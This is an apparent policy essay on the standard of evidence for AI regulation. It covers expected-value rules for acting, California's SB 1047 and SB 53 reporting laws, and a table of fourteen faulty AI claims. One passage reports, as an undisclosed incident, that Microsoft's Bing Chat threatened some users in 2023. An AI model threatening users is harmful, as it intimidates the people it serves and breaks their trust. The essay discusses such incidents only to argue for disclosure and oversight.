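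That prediction is reliable because physicists understand explosions. Nobody understands AI's effects on society nearly as well, and the experts who forecast the result of METR's first programming trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. A simulation therefore deserves more weight if its past predictions came true. ExxonMobil is a good example from the report. Its researchers' early projections of global warming were 63% to 83% accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

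Both groups want governments to produce the missing evidence and recommend four main ways to do it. The first is testing models before release, including by outsiders, with companies disclosing whether they paid the testers. Both groups also want companies to publish more about their safety practices. In a 2024 index of transparency, major developers averaged 31% for information on how they reduce risks and 15% for information on their models' effects after release.

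Another recommendation is a government system for reporting incidents, like those for aircraft and vaccines, with reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The last recommendation is legal protection for independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" from such penalties.

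### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call evidence indispensable but argue that a high threshold of evidence for regulation favors the status quo. While legislators wait for evidence, the companies that hold much of it carry on as before. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong.

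Companies also have a reason not to investigate risks. Lawyers commonly advise them against writing dangers down, because an engineer's worried email can help a plaintiff in court. Without a duty to document risks, a company that investigates them thoroughly may be more likely to lose a lawsuit than one that doesn't.

Years without an accident can also mislead, because they are weak evidence of safety when a harm is rare and severe. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

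In the paper, Casper and colleagues present three unattributed demands for more evidence as a guessing game. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress about SB 1047. They are hard to tell apart, but an honest scientist and a paid lobbyist can ask for more evidence in the same words. The tobacco companies' demand was dishonest because studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own research had confirmed it.

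Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) makes much the same case as Casper and colleagues but concedes that the tobacco analogy has limits, since some AI executives talk openly about their products' risks. She adds that they may do this to make regulators depend on them. The analogy is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know but a much weaker one for restricting what they sell, because it can't show that AI companies are hiding anything as damning as the tobacco files.

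Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had ties to AI companies that the statement didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The signatories later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The statement should have disclosed these ties from the start, though it did call for more transparency from AI companies.

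### Fifteen ways to get evidence

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, which is close to what the 2024 statement said about "highly committal policy". But they argue that poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 measures, grouped here by what each would provide.

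| Type | Measures |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government AI institute |
| Basic facts about models | Registration; a description of each model and its intended uses; a record of the computing power used |
| Risk assessment | Internal assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks |
| Safeguards | Reports on security; reports on shutdown procedures |
| Events after release | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
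| Outside scrutiny | Public access to documents, with redactions; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals'; protection for whistleblowers |

Some of these measures are more burdensome than others, and the more burdensome ones need a better justification than "we don't know enough yet". Registration means filling in a form, and Casper and colleagues are right that the harm from occasionally registering a harmless model is tiny. An independent assessment takes skilled people and deep access to the model. Labels change the product, and comparisons in court could change who wins a lawsuit.

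Developers may also fear that their own reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. That is a good reply as long as lawmakers interpret the information correctly, but an incident count without context could mislead them.

### How weak claims lead to costly rules

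The investor Martin Casado takes the opposite view in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), where he supports new kinds of regulation only where researchers understand AI's marginal risk. He recalls that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but says far more powerful models have since had "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 US presidential election, and he says he has seen no meaningful example of one swaying it.

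Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI. According to Fortune (2024), he told an audience that he had "a bias" and should not have been driving the debate over SB 1047. He also cites no study for his claim that AI appears "tremendously safe", although he objects to unsupported claims from the other side.

But he is right that weak claims can do harm. A legislator who believed that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks might have expected restrictions on AI models to stop most of them. A town could have turned down a data center because of a unit error, and a treasury could have based a robot tax on the claim of 97 million lost jobs. A low threshold for evidence would have accepted all three claims.

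How likely a harm must be to justify a rule and how well supported that estimate must be are separate standards. A government can reasonably act on a 10% chance of a disaster, but it still has to check that the 10% estimate is based on evidence. Some checks, such as dividing a town's water use by its population, take a minute, so a government can do them even when a decision is urgent.

### A rule for deciding when to act

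The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Economists have a simple rule for such choices, which is to act when the probability of the harm (*p*), multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid (*L*), exceeds the cost of acting (*C*):

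*p* × *L* > *C*

*L* covers only the damage the measure would prevent, which may be a small part of the total. *C* includes both the paperwork and the benefits of AI that people would lose.

Suppose a government fears that criminals will use a new kind of AI agent to attack hospitals' computers. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the threat is real. If it is, making AI companies check their customers' identities would prevent $2 billion of damage a year for five years, or $10 billion in total. The checks would cost $120 million a year, or $600 million over the five years. The expected benefit is 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion. That is $400 million more than the cost, so the checks are worth introducing.

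The break-even probability is *C* divided by *L*, here 6%. The government needs only enough evidence to put the probability of the attacks above 6%, even if it still thinks them unlikely. A legislator who insists on near-certainty is treating the checks as if they cost almost as much as the attacks would.

### When a study is worth waiting for

Researchers now offer the same government a one-year study for $20 million. The study has an 80% chance of detecting the threat if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. A positive result would raise the probability that the threat is real from 10% to 64%, and a negative one would lower it to about 2%, below the break-even point.

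If the government waits for the study, there is an 8% chance that the threat is real and the researchers find it. Identity checks would then prevent $8 billion of damage over the remaining four years and cost $480 million. There is also a 4.5% chance that a false alarm leads to $480 million of pointless checks. In millions of dollars, waiting is therefore worth:

0.08 × (8,000 − 480) − 0.045 × 480 − 20 = 560

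| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 |
| Require checks for five years, without a study | $400 million |
| Wait for the study, then require checks if it finds a threat | $560 million |
| Require checks now, run the study, and drop them after a year if it finds no threat | $640 million |

If the government can withdraw the checks later, it should start them now and use the study's results to decide whether to continue them. If it can't, it should wait for the study. But if half the damage would come in the first year, waiting would be worth only $320 million, less than going ahead without any study.

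A weak study may not be worth waiting for. The novice laboratory trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If this study had the same chance of detecting a real threat, a negative result would leave the probability at 7%, still above 6%, so the government would keep the checks whatever the researchers found. A study is worth waiting for only if one of its possible results would change the decision and it arrives before most of the damage.

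Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, as *Metis AI* (2026) explains. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies buying AI and adds a third option besides committing or waiting, which is to run a limited pilot and learn from it first. A temporary rule can likewise help a government learn before it commits to a permanent one.

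Harm can be irreversible too, which favors acting early. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), climate policy studies that use realistic numbers typically find that the risk of irreversible harm outweighs the value of waiting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that delay can cost many times more than early action when existing harm causes further harm. If losses from an AI-assisted scam doubled every three months, a year's delay would multiply them by 16. Other harms don't grow this way, such as a data center's water use, which is limited by its pipes and permit.

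The rule's weak point is *p*, which is often a guess. In the hospital example, an expert who put the probability of the threat at 1% would expect the five-year checks to lose $500 million, while one who put it at 20% would expect a gain of $1.4 billion. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that research on the probability would be more useful than research on the exact cost of the checks.

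Calculations of expected loss could justify almost any rule if someone imagines a big enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 trillion, for example, counts as an expected loss of $1 billion. Legislators should ask for evidence of how the disaster would happen before they accept a probability for it. They should also ask whether the rule itself could cause a disaster, for instance by delaying a medicine.

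### Different rules, different thresholds

Since the break-even point depends on what a rule costs, a single evidentiary threshold for all AI policy makes no sense.

| Rule | Cost if it proves unnecessary | Evidence that should normally be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, such as incident reports | Paperwork | A plausible way for harm to occur, and reason to think companies know things that others don't |
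| A restriction the government can lift, such as two years of identity checks | Lost sales and delayed benefits until it ends | A controlled study or several independent lines of evidence that put the probability above break-even |
| A ban that would be hard to undo | Benefits that people may never get back | Repeated results that apply to current models, and evidence that a milder rule would fail |

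A rule can be justified on less evidence if the possible harm is very severe or if a company is about to do something that can't be reversed. For example, a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it. That can justify delaying publication by a few months for testing, on less evidence than a permanent ban would need.

A restriction is reversible only if someone is willing to reverse it. Companies that sell compliance services may lobby to keep it, and officials may fear blame if something goes wrong after it is lifted. An expiry date in the law helps because legislators then have to vote to continue the restriction. Disclosure also has a hidden drawback, since companies can overwhelm a regulator with technical documents, a danger that Tran and colleagues call information capture.

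SB 1047 combined these types of rule. Its testing requirement was mostly a way to get evidence and needed little prior evidence to justify it. The duty to reduce dangers, backed by liability, was closer to a restriction, and Lofgren's complaint about missing standards had more force there.

Legislators can also agree in advance on what evidence should trigger a requirement. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, recommended such "if-then commitments" during the 2024 debate. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must show that users can't get that advice from it. Until a test shows the capability, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing. People who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming can still agree on what should happen if they do. Transformer argued for a legal duty to make these commitments, partly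 because a legislature that waits until the danger appears might need another two years to act.

An if-then commitment should state what happens if the test is inconclusive. The results of the novice trial, for example, were compatible with both a large benefit from AI and none, so a commitment that covered only "yes" and "no" would not have settled what to do. For severe harms, the safeguards could apply until the developer produces a better test, which would give the developer a reason to pay for one.

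### Laws that produce evidence

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions with their list of 15 goals. The European Union fully met nine through its AI Act, while the United States met one, by having an AI institute. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. Much of the information they require goes to regulators and to companies that build on the models, so outside researchers can't check it.

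In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, another California bill by Wiener, which left out most of SB 1047's restrictions. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Particle.news' *California Enacts First U.S. AI Transparency Law Requiring Safety Disclosures*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

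Companies must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement could be the most valuable part of the law, because outsiders have no other regular way to learn about unreleased models.

CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot get the incident reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted. The office's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law focuses on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power, although Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for overlooking smaller models.

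New York and Illinois were still considering similar bills when the California report came out, and both have since passed them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits should produce better evidence than companies' own summaries if the auditors can publish criticism.

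Incident reports are easy to misread. If they rise from 10 to 20 in a year while use of the models triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. A rise may also mean only that companies have become better at reporting. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues warn that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that incident reports complement trials but don't replace them. Regulators could prevent some mistakes by requiring companies to report each model's usage along with its number of incidents.

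*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks governments to set up more "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. But the new state laws mainly concern severe risks from the most advanced models, and the California report explicitly left out jobs and data centers. A legislator who wants to know how AI affects employment or exam results will need separate reporting rules, like those Utah adopted for water.

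## What the cases have in common, and which checks would have caught them

Reporting laws would fill some gaps in the evidence, but missing data caused few of the mistakes in the fourteen cases below. In the fourth column, "for" means the mistake made AI look more useful or less harmful than the evidence showed, and "against" means the opposite.

| Case | Fault | Where it entered | For or against AI | Time to correction | Cheapest check |
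|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials-science trial | Data that MIT had no confidence in | Study | For | 6 months | Phone the company |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Invented references | Government draft | Neither | 16 days | Look up all 67 references |
| AI behind 80% of ransomware attacks | No rule for which gangs counted | Study | Against | About 6 months | Ask for the rule |
| 95% of organizations get nothing from AI | Several definitions of success | Study | Against | None known | Ask what the 5% is a share of |
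| Blair institute's £41 billion | Assumed the fullest possible use of AI | Think tank | For | None known | Redo the sum with half the use |
| 97 million US jobs | No stated way to turn task ratings into job losses | Senate staff report | Against | None known | Ask for the conversion |
| Cerrillos data center | Liters instead of cubic meters | Government document | Against | About 7 months | Divide by the population |
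| Bottle of water per email | Energy estimate far too high | Estimate for a newspaper | Against | Still in a headline after 21 months | Divide by a server's power use |
| Data center water "hoax" | National share used to settle local disputes | Think tank | For | None known | Compare peak use with local capacity |
| ChatGPT and learning | Unlike studies combined, figures miscopied | Study | For | 11 months | Compare the average with the paper's own chart |
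| Student exercise on pandemics | No control group | Study | Against | No correction, but a controlled trial after almost 3 years | Ask what a search engine would have found |
| AI slows programmers | Narrow result applied to everyone | Press | Against | Still in a headline after a year | State the date, models and developers |
| AI in breast screening | Nonsignificant drop reported as real | Press | For | None known | Read the confidence interval |
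| AI and confidence at work | Author withheld the data | Study | Against | 5 months | Require the data before acceptance |

Twelve of these fourteen claims were already faulty in their original sources. The other two, the programming and breast-screening results, became faulty only when other people repeated them. A legislator who traces a number back to its source will therefore often find it stated there just as confidently, and will still have to ask how the source got it.

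Six of the claims were withdrawn or corrected by someone with the authority to do so: a minister, a university, a business school, two journals and the author of a book. Only the publisher of a think-tank paper or a Senate staff report can withdraw it, and these publishers have little reason to.

### Different faults need different checks

To find out whether evidence exists, somebody has to look outside the document, by phoning a company or looking up an article. Errors are often easier to catch, because a reader may be able to spot them from numbers on the same page.

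Recalculating doesn't help with the ransomware figure, because the division was right but nobody had explained what was being counted. A reader can only ask for the definition and leave the number out if nobody supplies one. When people read too much into a sound study, the writer of the article or briefing has to fix the mistake.

Preregistration would have stopped few of these mistakes. It would probably have helped with the 95% figure and the ransomware paper, because a useful plan has to define what counts as a success or as an AI-enabled gang. It might also have made Wang and Fan set a minimum standard for the studies they combined. Even in these three cases out of fourteen, somebody would have had to compare the plan with the paper. A GRADE rating would have marked down the meta-analysis and the student exercise but started the materials-science trial at "high". Both papers that journals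 later retracted had passed peer review.

The table has no cases of cherry-picked outcomes, perhaps only because they are hard to detect when nobody has registered a plan. Their absence is therefore a weak argument against preregistration.

### Exaggeration in press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They measured how common exaggeration was and linked exaggerated health news to exaggerated press releases.

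| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This doesn't prove that press offices mislead journalists, since a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to reporters. It's also unclear whether exaggeration increased coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others. The confidence interval for that difference ran from −9 to +22 percentage points, so a sizable increase is still possible.

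Sumner and colleagues took the journal article as their baseline, so a press release that faithfully repeats a bad paper counts as accurate. This limitation matters for claims about AI. The ransomware paper had the 80% claim in its subtitle, and a press release that copied it would have passed.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019, *Claims of causality in health news*) ran a randomized trial on 312 press releases from nine British press offices to find out whether better releases lead to better news. They suggested wording that matched the evidence for some releases, such as "may increase" for a correlation, and a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect for others. Some releases got both suggestions. The control group got a harmless change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

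News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time in the groups assigned to better wording and 52% of the time in the others. The difference for the stories' main claims was too small to distinguish from chance. Careful wording didn't seem to reduce coverage, since 55% of releases made the news either way.

The four-point gain is disappointing, but the trial was a weak test of careful wording. Many releases were already cautious, and press offices could refuse the suggestions, so they adopted new wording in only 35 of the 144 releases assigned to get it. Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording and found that headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. That comparison loses the benefit of randomization, because the studies that press offices describe carefully may differ from the rest.

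Press offices seem to have improved. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported fewer overstatements after the 2014 study, though the timing alone can't show that the study caused the fall. All of this research is about health, and AI companies often announce results on their own blogs rather than through a university press office. Still, a university publicizing a study of AI has little reason to fear that a careful headline will reduce coverage.

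### What think tanks cite, and who pays them

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on research, those documents came most often from think tanks, while the cited documents without research came mostly from other government bodies. A document counted as "science-based" if it had at least one scientific reference, so a think-tank paper that cited only Wang and Fan's meta-analysis would have qualified.

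Congressional committees tended to cite think tanks on the side of the party in control. The think tanks were also divided. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning ones cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Documents that cited research were less divided than those that didn't.

The two sides mostly use different research as well. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that only 6.7% of the scientific papers in their data had been cited by both sides. If partisanship made no difference, the figure would have been about 14%.

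*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, compares two think tank documents on the minimum wage, one from the left and one from the right. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both. The left-leaning think tank cited several papers on how the effects differ between groups of people, while the right-leaning one cited almost only research on employment and labor supply. Both could have quoted every source accurately and still left their readers with opposite impressions.

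Such divisions probably make mistakes harder to catch, because the people most likely to check a number are those who dislike it. Masley, who thinks people exaggerate AI's water use, found the error in Hao's book. A wrong figure that circulates only among people who welcome it may last much longer. But Kim and colleagues' data end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether think tanks divide over AI in the same way.

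Readers often can't find out who paid for a think tank's work either. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* rated only nine of the top 50 US think tanks as fully transparent about their funding. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 18 of the 50 disclosed nothing. It also describes an international survey in which 35% of responding think tanks in North America disclosed their funders, compared with 67% in Asia.

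About 40% of the 75 foreign-policy think tanks in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) named no donors. The institute is itself a think tank, and that title shows it has causes of its own. Knowing the donors would mainly have helped a busy reader decide which numbers in the table of cases to check first, and wouldn't have corrected any of them.

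### Borrowed authority

Three of the fourteen claims circulated under MIT's name: the materials-science trial, the ransomware figure and the 95% failure rate. Universities don't normally check their researchers' papers before release, so "an MIT study" often means only that some of the authors work at MIT.

Nobody can check everything, so it is reasonable to rely on the name of a respected institution, which has a reputation to lose. But this works only if the institution has put its reputation behind that particular document. Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, found that researchers from outside a field were more likely to cite its retracted papers, especially those from high-status journals. Outsiders probably rely on the journal's name because they are less able to judge the work, and legislators are outsiders in nearly every field they make laws about.

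A claim can also gain authority as people repeat it. Once the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had included the 44% figure, a member of Congress could have cited Congress's own researchers without mentioning a student's preprint. To guard against this, readers can ask who at the institution approved the document and what they checked. MIT's name also made the correction more effective, since CRS removed the study from its briefing the day the university disowned it.

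### Evidence in comments to regulators

Tran and colleagues began their November 2026 study of public comments on US federal AI dockets with 13,698 comments to ten agencies. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to pick out the citations. When they tested it against comments they had labeled by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, and about a fifth of what it picked out was wrong.

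Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. But 56% of the 779 commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

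A regulator therefore can't judge a comment by its number of footnotes. Forty references to the sender's own reports may offer less independent support than five references to work by separate research groups. Tran and colleagues didn't examine what each citation was meant to support, so their counts can't show how often commenters misused a source.

It is also unclear how much the evidence influences agencies. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule's binding text.

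### Citations that outlive a retraction

Retractions often come too late to reach the people who read the original. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes a study in which attention to flawed papers had typically faded before journals retracted them. The ChatGPT meta-analysis got roughly four-fifths of its views in the first month, and the retraction came about ten months after that.

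Policy writers also miss retractions. *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature* (Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel, 2023) found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted research, which is similar to some estimates for unretracted research. Approving citations were twice as common as critical ones and often came after the retraction.

Even medical guidelines sometimes cite retracted work. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references in 20,553 guidelines with a list of retractions. They found that 107 guidelines, about one in 190, cited work retracted more than five years earlier. None of the 42 citations they examined by hand mentioned the retraction. They couldn't find a retraction notice for four of the references, so the list of retractions also contained mistakes.

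Wikipedia's volunteers can correct a page at any time, but correcting a citation to a retracted paper took a median of 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

An office that publishes briefings can use software to check its references against a database of retractions in minutes. This check would often find nothing for claims about AI, because many of them never appear in a journal. Only two of the fourteen cases ended in a journal's retraction. Staff would also have to recheck preprints and think-tank papers by hand, perhaps once a year. CRS's correction is a good model for the next step, because it was dated and explained why the study had been removed.

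### What known failures can't show

All fourteen cases are in the table because somebody checked them and published the result. They show which check would have caught each claim, but not how often bad evidence reaches lawmakers or how much time the same checks would waste on sound claims.

Eight of the mistakes went against AI and five in its favor, but a difference like this could arise even if both sides were equally careless, because outsiders may check one side's claims more often. Suppose each side makes 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. If outsiders check a tenth of the claims in favor of AI and a fifth of the claims against it, they will find about five mistakes in the first group and ten in the second.

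The count of where mistakes entered is unreliable for a similar reason. Researchers usually publish their methods, so outsiders can find faults in them. The British government's £45 billion savings estimate isn't in the table because outsiders have seen too little of the calculation to tell whether or where it went wrong.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a search by researchers under Maxim Topaz at Columbia University for invented references in papers indexed by PubMed, a database of medical research. They estimated that the share of papers with such references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026.

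Systematic audits can be badly wrong too. In January 2026, Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models couldn't be traced to any real document. A reader asked how the 17% related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures, and İlter re-examined the data. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports that the software had garbled many references while reading them from PDF files. The corrected count was 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%, and 11 of the 13 were in two papers.

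At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft policy were fake. That is 9%, about 60 times İlter's corrected rate. Policy documents may well have a higher rate than academic surveys, but a document that made the news for its fake references is weak evidence of how common they are in others. The same is true of a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect by one count, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*.

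Researchers could estimate the error rate for AI policy by drawing 200 numerical claims at random from policy documents and tracing each to its source. If 20 were wrong, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours for each press release and its related articles. At that pace, one person could check 200 claims in four or five months, but nobody seems to have done such a study.
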